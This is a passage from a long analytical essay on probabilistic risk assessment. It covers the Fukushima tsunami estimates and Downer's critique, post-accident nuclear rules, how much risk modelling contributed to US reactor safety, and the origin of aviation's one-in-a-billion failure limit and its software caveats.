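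0.5 × 0.1 ÷ 530 ≈ 0.000094 per year

That is about one in 10,600, nearly as high as the one in 10,000 that NRC staff use as a benchmark for core damage from all causes combined. A logic tree weights a disputed earthquake by how plausible it is. Under the deterministic method, the earthquake was either included or excluded, and TEPCO could leave it out until the experts agreed.

However, an analyst who doubted the warning could have chosen a weight of 5% and reported one in 106,000. NISA would have had to challenge that choice, and it had challenged little else. In July 2012, Japan's parliamentary inquiry called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. Downer cites a minister's testimony that the regulator had rejected international standards on disaster response because adopting them "would undermine public trust". A regulator with that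 attitude might well have accepted a reassuring PRA.

Another problem, the Investigation Committee pointed out, was that probabilistic tsunami estimates relied on the few events with detailed records. Rare tsunamis known mainly from old documents, such as Jogan, were hard to model, so analysts left them out of the database.

The order of events also suggests that TEPCO did not lack a model. For almost three years before the tsunami, it had the result of the calculation that came closest to the real wave, which was deterministic. The Society's probabilistic research, meanwhile, gave TEPCO a reason to treat the 2002 warning as a matter for further study. Japan lacked a rule that forced TEPCO to act on such a result, or at least to report it promptly. Either a tsunami PRA requirement or a deadline for reassessing the design height could have done this.

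Several of the upgrades Acton and Hibbs had in mind did not depend on PRA either. According to *Why Fukushima was preventable*, PreventionWeb's summary of their paper, European countries strengthened their plants after a flood at a French one in 1999, and the United States acted after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

### Downer's argument

John Downer, a sociologist at the University of Bristol, interprets the accident differently. Like the critic Kaplan and Garrick answered, he worries about accidents that no analyst has considered, and he concludes that nobody can reliably calculate the chance of a nuclear disaster. He finds that risk assessments keep their authority after each disaster because experts and commentators explain the failures away in four ways.

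The boldest defence of the risk assessment is to deny that it failed. The American Nuclear Society wrote that Fukushima "could actually be considered a 'success'", given that nobody had designed the plant for a disaster of that size. Downer replies that choosing the right size of disaster is part of the assessment. His reply is convincing, and the 2008 calculation strengthens it.

Downer rejects the argument that the failure has no bearing on plants elsewhere because the reactors were old or the regulators were Japanese. He points out that the reactors were an American design still in use at 23 US units, and that American regulators had repeatedly approved it. The tsunami method was not unique to Japan either. The Japan Society of Civil Engineers notes that the NRC and the International Atomic Energy Agency had both cited its guidelines in their reports. *Study says Fukushima disaster was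 preventable* (2015) reports that Costas Synolakis, co-author of a 2015 paper on the disaster, pointed to recent tsunami studies around the world with underestimates as large as Fukushima's. The collusion that the parliamentary inquiry described may have been worse in Japan than elsewhere, but NRC staff had also put off an inspection at Davis-Besse based on an incomplete estimate.

Another defence is that the assessments would have been right if people had followed the rules. Downer replies that people in every organisation break rules, and that written rules cannot cover every situation. If a plant's calculated accident rate is one in 100,000 years, even rare lapses can add more risk than everything else in the calculation. This defence hardly applies to the tsunami estimates, because the rules had allowed TEPCO to wait.

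The last defence is that experts have found the error and corrected it. Downer accepts that assessments improve in this way, but says nobody can know how many errors remain. He doubts that the public would tolerate the number of accidents needed to find them all.

Downer's argument has a weakness when applied to Fukushima, because the 5.7-metre design height came from a deterministic method and nobody had completed a tsunami PRA for the plant. He treats the accident as a failure of probabilistic assessment and claims that PRA drives almost every decision in nuclear regulation, but there was no tsunami PRA for the accident to prove wrong. His criticism does apply to the general assurances given before 2011, when, he writes, people often quoted a severe accident rate of one in 100,000 years per reactor. Such a figure is little help in judging the safety of a coastal plant whose owner has never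 analysed the risk of flooding.

Downer also shows that experts hide doubts they discuss among themselves. In 2004 guidance, the NRC told staff to avoid saying "I cannot guarantee" in public. In a later paper, Downer cautions against treating all of this as deception, because complex technical claims are often ambiguous. He wants policymakers to treat risk assessments as judgements open to challenge, and to plan for meltdowns rather than assume they will not happen.

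The Investigation Committee's recommendations draw on both readings. The committee told owners to analyse every external hazard, including floods, volcanoes and fires, even where PRA methods were immature. It also told them to prepare for any disaster that could devastate a large area, "regardless of its probability of occurrence". Such preparation provides some protection if the analysis is wrong.

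### New rules in Japan and the United States

In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), an independent body outside the industry ministry. Its rules of July 2013 required owners to prepare for severe accidents, and existing plants had to meet the new standards before restarting. Each owner has to set a new design tsunami for its site. The rules also list types of accident that every plant must be able to handle. Owners use PRA, including studies of earthquakes and tsunamis, to look for others to add for their own plant, but they cannot use it to remove any from the list.

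Japanese companies had few people who could do this work. The EPRI Journal's *EPRI Trains Nuclear Power Industry on How to Identify and Assess Risks* reports that EPRI began six-week PRA courses in Japan in 2014, and that the first four courses trained more than 140 staff from the utilities and the regulator. In 2017 the 11 nuclear utilities adopted a joint plan for using risk estimates in decisions. The NRA started a new inspection system in April 2020, modelled on the NRC's Reactor Oversight Process. Licensing remains largely deterministic. In November 2024 the NRA rejected the restart of Tsuruga Unit 2 because it could not rule out an active fault under the reactor, without any calculation of how likely the fault was to move.

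In the United States, Downer notes, an NRC review after the accident concluded that the agency's assessments did not adequately weigh threats to emergency generators. In March 2012 the NRC ordered every plant to obtain portable pumps, generators and hoses, protect them from natural hazards, and plan how to use them to keep the fuel cool if all AC power failed. Owners had to assume that every reactor on a site would lose power at once, which the station blackout rule had not required. The industry also set up two national depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, to send more equipment to any plant within about a day.

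The NRC based this order on a declaration that the equipment was necessary for adequate protection of the public, a category exempt from the Backfit Rule's cost-benefit test, and not on a calculated reduction in risk. Portable equipment is useful because crews can connect it whatever the cause of the blackout, even one that nobody has modelled, but it has to survive the event. In 2019 the commissioners made the order a permanent rule. They voted three to two to remove a staff proposal that would have required all owners to protect the equipment against the latest estimates of floods and earthquakes at their sites. The NRC would instead decide plant by plant whether a higher estimate required any change.

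## How much risk modelling contributed to nuclear safety

US nuclear plants became safer after 1980 by almost every available measure. Risk modelling contributed to this by helping owners find and fix weaknesses and by helping to produce the blackout rule. How much of the improvement it accounts for is much less certain, because the industry's estimates mix its effects with those of better equipment, training and management, and there have been too few core melts to tell.

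### The industry's estimates

The industry bases its case on calculated core damage frequencies. According to the EPRI paper that Markley forwarded in 2001, the average frequency for US plants fell by nearly a factor of three between 1992, when owners had completed the first plant-by-plant studies, and 2000. Over the same period, unplanned shutdowns fell more than fourfold, and events that the NRC classed as significant fell tenfold, from about 0.3 to 0.03 per reactor per year.

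*Safety and Operational Benefits of Risk-Informed Initiatives* (Gaertner, Canavan and True, 2008) extended EPRI's series. The average core damage frequency fell from 3.2 per 100,000 reactor-years in 2000 to 2.0 in 2005, just over a fifth of its 1992 level. NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020) reports a tenfold fall since the early 1990s.

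Plants also ran more of the time as safety improved, so owners did not sacrifice either safety or output for the other. The median plant was available to produce 62.7% of its maximum output in 1980 and 91.1% in 2000.

Markley wrote that the 2001 paper "appears to promote the notion" that the industry's better performance was directly linked to its use of risk information, but he did not argue the point further in his memo. He also noted that the paper barely addressed complaints about public access to the plants' PRAs. Without that access, outsiders cannot check EPRI's averages. The averages also cover only accidents that begin inside the plant, so they leave out earthquakes.

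### What lies behind the falling figures

A plant's calculated core damage frequency can fall because the owner improves the plant, because breakdowns become rarer, or because analysts revise the model. Gaertner and colleagues attribute the decline to all three, and to risk-informed programmes. To see how much revised models mattered, they put newer performance data into an old NRC model and changed nothing else. The calculated frequency fell about fourfold, so revised models cannot explain most of the decline.

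NEI did a similar test with the NRC's current models of six common plant types. It ran each model with current data and again with data from before the risk-informed programmes:

| Change in the data | Average improvement in core damage frequency | Range across the six plants |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer events that could start an accident | 3.0 times | 1.8 to 4.9 |
| More reliable components | 2.1 times | 1.3 to 3.4 |
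| More reliable components, allowing for more time out of service | 1.9 times | 1.3 to 2.6 |
| All changes together | 4.3 times | 2.7 to 6.8 |

Some of this "performance data" is estimated. In EPRI's test, the calculated risk from large pipe breaks fell 14-fold. No US power reactor has had such a break, so much of that fall must come from analysts lowering their estimate of how often one would happen. The calculated risk from losses of grid power, which happen often enough for analysts to measure their frequency, only halved.

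NEI's test measures the effect of every change in performance since the early 1990s, whatever caused it, so it cannot isolate the "Impact of Risk-Informed Initiatives", which is how NEI presents the result. NEI itself also credits the NRC, the industry's own inspectors and a stronger safety culture. The only change in the data that NEI traces mainly to risk-informed rules is that equipment was available less of the time, which made the plants slightly less safe. The rules let owners keep equipment out of service for longer and do more maintenance while the reactor was running. NEI argues that the extra maintenance also made the equipment more reliable, which is plausible, but the test does not establish it.

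The two NEI figures do allow a rough estimate of what plant modifications achieved. If the average risk fell tenfold and better performance data account for a factor of 4.3, the remainder is

10 ÷ 4.3 ≈ 2.3

This remainder includes most of the repairs prompted by PRA, because NEI's test held each plant's design and procedures constant. It also includes revisions to the models, which did not make any plant safer. The repairs therefore probably cut the average calculated risk by no more than about half. This estimate is rough because the tenfold fall is an industry-wide average, while the 4.3 comes from six plants. It also leaves out indirect effects. For example, the Maintenance Rule used PRA to direct attention to the most important equipment, which may have made that equipment more reliable.

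Fire protection provides more direct evidence. Owners of 43 reactors still in operation chose a risk-informed fire rule over the older fixed requirements, according to the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. NEI reports that almost all the plants that switched made changes that lowered their core damage frequency. About half ended up with a lower calculated risk than if they had fully met the old rule, and the group's combined risk fell by roughly 50%. Owners made these changes because of the risk analysis, although the size of the benefit again depends on the models.

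Other risk-informed programmes mainly saved work. At Nine Mile Point 2 in New York, the owner dropped 97 of 135 required pipe inspections. Workers received less radiation as a result, but that does not make an accident less likely.

### Accident precursors

Core damage is so rare that the NRC also measures how close plants have come to it. In 1978, Lewis and colleagues recommended that the agency use the methods of the Reactor Safety Study to analyse real incidents. The NRC began its Accident Sequence Precursor programme the following year.

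Analysts start with the reports that owners must file after faults and unplanned shutdowns. They discard most and analyse the rest using a PRA of the plant, altered to match what happened. If equipment was broken and nothing else went wrong, the score is the extra probability of core damage over the time it was broken. If something happened that could have started an accident, such as a loss of grid power, the score is the probability that core damage would have followed. An event generally counts as a precursor if it scores at least one in a million, although some plants have a higher threshold for events that could have started an accident.

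*Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) describes how this worked for 2024. Owners filed 165 reports, and the first screening removed 141. Nine of the other 24 were precursors, and an inspection finding added a tenth. One of the ten precursors was a loss of grid power at South Texas 1 in July. Analysts estimated that such an event had a 4 in a million chance of damaging the core.

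#### The long-run fall

The most serious precursors, which the NRC calls significant, score at least one in 1,000. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) lists all of them except Three Mile Island, where the core was actually damaged. Adding up their scores gives a rough measure of how many core damage accidents they could have been expected to cause:

| Period | Significant precursors | Sum of their scores |
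|---|---|---|
| 1969 to 1979 | 41 | 1.0 |
| 1980s | 12 | 0.04 |
| 1990s | 3 | 0.01 |
| 2000 to 2024 | 1 | 0.006 |

The improvement is very large, especially as the country had far more reactors in the later periods. The first row also matches experience quite well, since one US power reactor melted down in that period. But the match depends heavily on two events. The Browns Ferry fire scored 0.4, and a 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California scored 0.3.

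The early scores are less reliable than the later ones. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), analysts acknowledged that the event trees used for 1969 to 1981 were inadequate. The NRC says the simplified calculations it used until 1992 may have exaggerated some risks. But early screening usually discarded failures that left a working backup, so the precursor count for the 1970s and 1980s is probably too low.

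The timing suggests that PRA does not deserve most of the credit. The largest fall came around 1980, when few plants had a PRA, and significant precursors were already much rarer by the time owners completed their studies in 1992. PRA did influence some of the rules of the 1980s. According to NEI, the NRC used risk estimates to justify a 1984 rule on failed shutdowns, the subject of the dispute in 1969. However, automatic shutdown had also failed twice within days at Salem 1 in New Jersey in 1983, so the agency also had evidence from actual failures.

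The list also shows that ranking incidents by score can fail to single out an important one. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse in September 1977, which foreshadowed Three Mile Island, scored one in 1,000, the lowest value that qualifies for the list, and dozens of other events scored higher.

#### The past decade

Hunter counted 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period in the programme's history. An earlier NRC report listed 138 for the ten years it covered. Within the latest decade, Hunter found no statistically significant trend in the overall rate (p = 0.6) and no trend in the total risk from precursors. Two losses of grid power accounted for about 65% of that risk.

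With so few events, a real trend would be easy to miss. If the 74 precursors had split evenly between the two halves of the decade, the 95% confidence interval for the change in their rate would run from a fall of more than a third to a rise of more than half.

Hunter concludes from the absence of any rising trend that owners' risk management is effective, and reports no sign that risk-informed changes have cumulatively increased risk. The data are consistent with both statements but do little to support the first, because a flat rate could have many causes. Failures of emergency diesel generators are also a concern. They produced 16 precursors in three years, equalling the record set in 1990 to 1992, when the country had more reactors. This increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.2).

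Results for 2025 were good but not very informative. The NRC placed 90 of 95 reactors in its best performance category, according to Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026). The standard is modest because the agency set the thresholds for many of its indicators at levels that about 95% of plants already met in 1997 and 1998. The NRC's *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists no event at a commercial nuclear plant.

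### Other reasons for the improvement

#### The industry's own inspectors

After Three Mile Island, US plant owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants and spread good practice. Its inspection teams include staff from other companies, and it reports its grades to chief executives but does not publish them. The industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. Joseph Rees, a political scientist, argued in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that this peer pressure transformed the industry, because every owner knew that an accident at one plant could shut down the others.

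INPO's records suggest that much of the improvement came from better management in general. By 2018, the rate of industrial accidents at nuclear plants was about a seventh of its level in the 1980s. A PRA of a reactor core does not model accidents such as falls from ladders, so it is unlikely to have caused this decline. Whatever made the workplace safer, such as closer supervision or better procedures, may have made the reactors safer too. Part of the decline may also reflect safer workplaces across the economy.

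The record of unplanned shutdowns supports the same conclusion. The median plant had 7.3 automatic shutdowns in 1980 and none in 2000. Across the industry, unplanned shutdowns fell from 285 in 1988 to about 200 in 1992, before owners could have made much use of their new risk studies. PRA had identified these shutdowns as a source of risk, but owners also wanted to avoid them because a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down.

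INPO's contribution is hard to separate from that of PRA. *An Overview of Current Risk-Informed Decision-Making Research Activities* (Coyne, 2024) describes equipment data collected by INPO as a key input to the NRC's risk models. If an owner replaces a pump because INPO's records show that it often fails and a PRA shows that the failure matters, both contributed to the improvement. Any percentage assigned to each would be arbitrary.

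#### Training and experience

After Three Mile Island, owners also installed simulators that copied their own control rooms to train operators. They rewrote emergency procedures so that operators could respond to symptoms such as falling pressure without first working out what had gone wrong. These changes directly addressed the mistakes made in the accident. The accident prompted the changes, although the Reactor Safety Study had already warned about human error.

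New plants also tend to have faults that staff find and fix in the first few years. Davis-Besse had three significant precursors in the last four months of 1977, soon after it started up, and Three Mile Island 2 melted down after only about three months of commercial service. Much of the US fleet was young in the 1970s and mature by the 1990s, so accident risk would probably have fallen somewhat even without new rules or models. Closing weak plants could also have improved the averages, but NEI found that leaving out closed plants made little difference to the trends since 2000.

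#### Reactors sold to private owners

In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), the economist Catherine Hausman found evidence that commercial incentives mattered. She studied the sale of about half of US reactors by price-regulated utilities to companies that sold power on the open market. Some policymakers had feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. Hausman compared changes in safety at the sold reactors with changes at the others over the same period, using measures such as unplanned shutdowns, fires and workers' radiation doses. She found that safety improved after the sales and that the reactors also generated more electricity.

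The NRC regulated both groups under the same risk-informed rules, so those rules alone cannot explain the difference. The new owners may have used PRA more actively, but Hausman did not test this. They also had a strong reason to avoid breakdowns, because they lost revenue whenever a reactor stopped. None of her measures is a direct estimate of the risk of a core melt.

### The French comparison

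France has built a good safety record with PRA in a smaller role. Its regulators rely mainly on deterministic analysis and use PRA as a supplement. One state-owned company, EDF, runs all the country's power reactors, which are pressurised-water reactors of a few standard designs. EDF must re-examine each reactor every ten years and bring it closer to current standards. Many other countries require similar reviews, but the NRC instead relies on continuous inspection and acts when new information appears.

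France's pressurised-water reactors have run for about 2,400 reactor-years without a core melt, which is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as one melt in 800 reactor-years. US reactors have run for about 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another, which is compatible with a rate as high as one in 1,500. These records therefore cannot show which country's reactors are safer, let alone whether PRA accounts for any difference.

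Standardisation would complicate the comparison even with better data. EDF can apply one improvement to dozens of reactors, but one fault can also affect many at once. After finding cracks in cooling pipes at the Civaux plant in 2021, EDF shut down about a dozen reactors for inspection or repair. PRA also contributed to safety in France by showing how dangerous a reactor could be while shut down. The French record is evidence that safety does not depend on putting PRA at the centre of regulation, but it does not show that PRA adds nothing.

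### Predicted and observed core melts

The most obvious test of the models is whether cores have melted about as often as analysts predicted. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, including about 5,000 in the United States. The observed rate depends on how one counts the accidents:

| Events included | Number | Average reactor-years per event | 95% confidence interval |
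|---|---|---|---|
| United States: Three Mile Island | 1 | 5,000 | 900 to 200,000 |
| World: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima | 3 | 6,700 | 2,300 to 32,000 |
| World: the same, counting each melted reactor at Fukushima | 5 | 4,000 | 1,700 to 12,000 |
| World: the three accidents and three partial melts in other designs | 6 | 3,300 | 1,500 to 9,100 |

The partial melts were at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. A broader count would include experimental reactors. Counting reactors suits a prediction made per reactor-year. However, the interval in the third row is too narrow because it treats the three Fukushima melts as independent, when one tsunami caused them all.

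Even the count of three accidents contradicts the most optimistic predictions. If every reactor in the world had a core melt rate of one in 100,000 years, a figure often quoted before Fukushima, the chance of three or more accidents in 20,000 reactor-years would be about 0.11%. At one in 10,000 years, it would be 32%. The first rate was therefore almost certainly too low as a worldwide average, while the second is compatible with the record.

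Defenders of the models can fairly reply that this is weak evidence about a particular US plant today. Chernobyl was a Soviet design unlike any US power reactor, and nobody had completed a tsunami PRA for Fukushima. Many plants have improved since their early years. But excluding those accidents can bias the result because, as Downer warned, analysts may also have missed the cause of the next accident. EPRI's averages would not have included a tsunami.

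The US record alone cannot confirm the improvement that the industry reports. If the true core damage frequency had been one in 10,000 per reactor-year throughout the 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island, the chance of no further core melt would have been 64%. At a fifth of that frequency, the chance would have been 91%, which is only about 1.4 times as high, so the absence of core melts is weak evidence for the lower figure. Today's fleet of about 95 reactors would have to run for almost 1,600 years without a core melt to show with 95% confidence that the average frequency is below EPRI's 2005 estimate of 2 in 100,000.

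## Automatic landing, Concorde and the one-in-a-billion rule

British aviation regulators began to use probability estimates in the 1960s, when manufacturers wanted airliners to land themselves in fog and there was no service record to judge the equipment by. Work on Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, then extended the method to the whole aircraft. This work led to a limit that US and European regulators still use, under which each catastrophic failure condition should occur less than once in a billion flight hours on average. A failure condition is the effect of one or more failures on the aircraft and the people in it.

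### The fail-safe principle

The earliest rules specified what designers had to build. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* quotes one that required guards on chain sprockets so that the chain could not jam. Tye and Lloyd (1981) pointed out in *Is it Safe?* that such rules set no failure rates and allowed for breakdowns by requiring duplicate or standby systems "in a somewhat arbitrary fashion".

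Under the more general fail-safe principle, designers must assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however unlikely, and must make sure that no such failure is catastrophic. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies US aircraft, still starts from this principle. The FAA exempts only failures that any experienced person would agree won't happen, and manufacturers may not use a probability calculation to argue for the exemption.

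The FAA's definition of a single failure includes any group of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent, so it covers common-cause failures, whereas the nuclear single-failure criterion was aimed at random ones. *Planning for super safety* (2000) argues that air transport could not have reached its present safety level without fail-safe design, even with the latest technology.

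However, the principle does not determine how reliable each duplicate has to be. This mattered less before the 1950s, when most aircraft systems were simple and self-contained. The main exception was the electrical system, which several other systems depended on. As designers added more systems that relied on one another, they needed a way to judge which combinations of failures were unlikely enough to accept.

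### Automatic landing

British companies led the development of automatic landing in the late 1950s. By March 1964 the Royal Air Force's V-bombers and Argosy transports had fully automatic systems, according to Hansard (1964), the record of debates in Parliament. Mentour Pilot's *Blind Faith* explains that the original military design had only one channel, so a single fault could make it fail, which was unacceptable for an airliner.

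The manufacturers asked the Air Registration Board, which set Britain's airworthiness requirements at the time, how reliable a civil system had to be. The Board could not answer from experience with automatic landings, so it used years of data on the causes of ordinary landing accidents to set a target of less than one fatal accident in ten million automatic landings. *The necessity for all weather operations* describes this as "a higher level than yet attained".

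The Board's first paper on the subject dates from November 1961, according to the reference list of Tait (1994) in *Reliability, safety and civil aviation*. Seven years later the requirements were still technical notes and working drafts. *Autolanding and Safety* (1968) attributes this to the Board's reluctance to make arbitrary rules for such a new operation.

An example with invented numbers shows how the target affected design. Suppose an autopilot fails once in 1,000 hours, and a failure in the last 30 seconds before touchdown is always fatal. The chance of a fatal failure on each landing is:

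(30 ÷ 3,600) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.0000083

This is 83 times the target. A single autopilot would have to run for about 83,000 hours between failures to meet it. With two autopilots that fail independently, and a perfect changeover between them, the chance that both fail in those 30 seconds is about 7 in 100 billion, less than a thousandth of the target.

Elliott Brothers, which made the autopilot for the Vickers VC10 airliner, followed this reasoning. Lumsden explains in *Autoland Development for the VC10* that the company chose two monitored autopilots because each then needed only a practical level of reliability. It gave them separate power supplies and circuits to reduce the risk of a shared fault. The fail-safe principle alone would have required some kind of backup, so the target was not the only reason for the second autopilot, but engineers could use it to work out whether two were enough.

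In service, the two autopilots were less independent than the calculation assumed. When the first disconnected, the second was often slightly out of step, and the resulting lurch disconnected it as well. The system also had too many unnecessary disconnections for landings in the lowest visibility. British Airways gave it up in 1973, probably in large part because the VC10's routes rarely needed it.

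The Hawker Siddeley Trident, which flew to foggier European cities, used automatic landing much more. On 10 June 1965, a Trident arriving at Heathrow made the first "Autoflare" landing on a scheduled passenger flight, according to *Ear‐to‐ground* (1965). In an Autoflare landing, the autopilot raises the nose just before touchdown.

### Where one in a billion comes from

Concorde posed the same problem on a larger scale, because its systems were more advanced and complex than those of earlier airliners. *Aircraft system safety*, a City University PhD thesis, reports that Concorde's engineers borrowed NASA's methods for tracing the effects of failures and added estimates of how likely the failures were.

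The British regulator started from the overall rate of severe accidents, which was about one per million flight hours. Problems with the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of these accidents. The regulator reasoned that a new aircraft should do no worse, so its systems should cause a severe accident less than once in ten million hours.

Nobody could check a design against this total without analysing every system and adding up the results, which the regulator found impractical. It therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the risk:

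10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion per flight hour

Accounts differ on when this last step happened. The thesis places it early in Concorde's design. The FAA writes that the Concorde standard limited only the combined risk, and that the British requirements that followed introduced the figure for each condition. *System Design and Analysis*, guidance from the Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), a group of European regulators, says that the figure of 100 was "assumed, arbitrarily".

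The other inputs are rough too. Vertical puts the accident rate in the 1970s at about four per million hours. If systems caused a tenth of those accidents, they caused four in every ten million hours, so a limit of one in ten million required an improvement. The one-tenth share is at least plausible. The thesis cites a study of 728 accidents between 1985 and 2004, each of which could have been prevented by removing one cause. Design was that cause in 47 of them, or 6.5%.

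The one-in-a-billion limit applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, so the risks add up when an aircraft has many of them. Suppose an airliner flies 100,000 hours in its lifetime and has 100 such conditions, each with a chance of exactly one in a billion per flight hour. Each condition has a one in 10,000 chance of happening to that aircraft, but together they have a chance of about one in 100. The rules call a condition at the limit "extremely improbable", which the FAA defines as not expected to occur in the whole operational life of all aircraft of the type. Each condition meets that definition on its own, but a fleet of 1,000 such aircraft would lose about ten to all 100 conditions combined.

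The Concorde team also learned to guard against becoming "probability happy". According to the thesis, its engineers at first focused on failure probabilities and almost excluded engineering judgement, so they risked adjusting numbers to meet targets while missing more basic questions about how the systems interacted.

### How the rule spread

The programmes for the Boeing 747, Douglas DC-10 and Airbus A300 adopted similar methods. Tait lists a Concorde standard on system analysis from July 1969 and a version of the general British requirements from November 1971. Tye and Lloyd explained the method in a series of articles in 1981 and in the Civil Aviation Authority's book *Systematic Safety* (1982).

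In the United States, the FAA set the basic criteria in 1970 in section 25.1309 of its regulations for large airliners. The section uses terms such as "extremely improbable" without giving numbers. The FAA added those in an advisory circular of September 1982, and a second version in 1988 was closely aligned with the European guidance. Today both US and European regulators grade failure conditions as follows:

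| Failure condition | Typical effect | Limit on average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort for passengers | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly more work for the crew, or possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to do their jobs reliably, or a few people seriously hurt or killed | 1 in 10 million |
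| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The limits are approximate because failure data are imprecise, so the FAA's guidance allows a calculated probability up to three times the limit for hazardous and catastrophic conditions. Manufacturers don't have to calculate a probability for minor conditions, and they may propose another way to comply with the regulation. Meeting the limit is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The fail-safe principle applies separately, so a single failure that would destroy the aircraft is unacceptable even if its probability is one in a trillion.

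Aircraft design began moving from deterministic requirements to a probabilistic approach decades before the late 1990s to 2010s, when Touzet and colleagues place aviation's shift. The Air Registration Board was working on automatic landing requirements in 1961, the Concorde standard dates from 1969, and the FAA published its probability figures in 1982. The later dates fit the spread of safety management systems, which are organisations' required routines for finding hazards, rating their risk, acting on them and checking the result. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air transport, published its first manual on these systems in 2006 and made them an international standard in 2013. Any effect of probability targets on accidents should therefore appear first in the records of aircraft designed in the 1960s and 1970s.

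### How an assessment works

Tye and Lloyd argued that a large airliner can fail in so many ways that only a methodical search is likely to find the important ones. The manufacturer begins by listing what the aircraft and each of its systems do. For each function, engineers ask what would happen if it stopped, worked wrongly or failed without the crew noticing. They also consider combinations of failures, because several minor problems with a common cause can be hazardous together.

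Next they grade each failure condition by its worst credible effect, taking into account the phase of flight, the weather and what the crew would have to do. The grade determines how probable the condition is allowed to be. Engineers can often justify a simple, familiar system by judgement and its service record. For a complex system whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, they normally need a detailed numerical analysis.

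They then build a fault tree for the failure condition and enter failure rates for the components. Tye and Lloyd described the mathematics as generally quite simple. The City University thesis reproduces part of an assessment of an electrical system by the manufacturer Goodrich:

| Failure condition | Limit per flight hour | Calculated probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of one main AC circuit | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 3,600 |
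| Loss of two main AC circuits | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 4.4 million |
| Loss of two control and display units | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 210 million |
| Loss of all four DC circuits and both batteries | 1 in a billion | 1 in 19 billion |

Such low figures depend on redundancy. *The Concept of an Autonomic Avionics Platform and the Resulting Software Engineering Challenges* (2021) puts a realistic failure rate for avionics hardware at about one in 100,000 hours, or 10,000 times the limit for a catastrophic condition. If two such units fail independently, the chance that both fail in a one-hour flight is one in ten billion, within the limit. But if 1% of each unit's failures come from a cause that disables both, the chance rises to about one in ten million, 100 times the limit. To meet the limit, no more than about one in 10,000 failures could have a shared cause, and a manufacturer would need an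 enormous amount of operating experience to measure a fraction that small.

Engineers therefore look for shared causes directly, in three ways. Zonal safety analysis checks each part of the aircraft for equipment that could damage its neighbours. Particular risk analysis considers events such as a bird strike, a burst tyre or lightning, which could affect several systems at once. Common mode analysis looks for mistakes in specification, design, manufacture or maintenance that would affect every duplicate. If engineers find a shared cause that could be catastrophic, they cannot just enter a small probability in the fault tree, but have to redesign the system or show that its parts are independent.

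Aircraft safety assessments differ most from nuclear PRAs in how they treat human error. A nuclear PRA estimates how often operators make mistakes, which the FAA considers infeasible for pilots. If a warning is easy to recognise and the response does not overload the crew, the assessment may assume that the crew responds correctly. This assumption contributed to the misjudged assessment of the Boeing 737 MAX (see below). Manufacturers are supposed to test such assumptions with pilots and human factors specialists, using simulators where necessary.

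The FAA also leaves out emergency exits and lighting, because it has no reliable way to estimate how often passengers will need to evacuate, or in what conditions. It requires particular design features or reliability tests instead.

### Why software has no failure probability

Hardware wears out or breaks at rates that engineers can measure, whereas any fault in software is present from the start and appears only when the program receives inputs that trigger it. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, accept that such inputs arrive unpredictably, so in principle a program does have a failure rate. But they show that nobody could test a program for long enough to confirm a rate as low as the rules would require.

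A system may be required to have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If it just met that limit, a single copy would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before its first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

Butler and Finelli also examined models that predict a program's reliability from how quickly testers find and fix its faults. They applied one of these models to data from six experimental programs. Even if the observed rate of improvement continued indefinitely, finding the last fault that had to be removed would take tens of thousands of years or more. Running duplicate copies of a program doesn't solve the problem, because each copy contains the same faults. Having separate teams write different versions may help, but different programmers can make similar mistakes, so the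 versions may not fail independently.

Regulators therefore control how manufacturers develop the software. According to the JAA guidance, nobody can feasibly assess how many errors, or what kinds, remain after testing. Manufacturers usually follow an industry standard called DO-178. They assign the software a level from E to A according to how much harm its failure could cause. Level A, the most critical, requires the most rigorous checks that the software's requirements are right and that the program meets them.

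This is a sensible response to the limits of testing, but it leaves programming errors out of the final number. A fault tree can show that hardware failures will disable a flight-control computer less than once in a billion hours. It does not measure how likely a programming error is to do so, even if the developers met every requirement of the highest level.

### Can anyone check the number?

The assumed number of catastrophic failure conditions is a convention, and regulators have never required manufacturers to show that an aircraft has no more than 100. A design with 300 conditions, all at the limit, would have three times the intended total risk and could still meet the target for each. In practice, many conditions may be well below the limit, as the loss of all DC power was in the Goodrich example. The FAA says its numbers are not accident-rate goals. It has kept them since Concorde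 because, it says, service experience has shown that fail-safe design combined with the numerical guidance achieves acceptable safety. This is a reasonable defence of the whole method, but service experience with the combination cannot show how much the numerical guidance contributes.

Regulators also have to decide which aircraft should meet the limit. The Air Current reports that US and European regulators disagree about electric air taxis. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants commercial ones to meet the same standard as jetliners.

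The limit is also too strict to confirm by experience alone. If failures occur at random at a constant rate, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a billion hours requires

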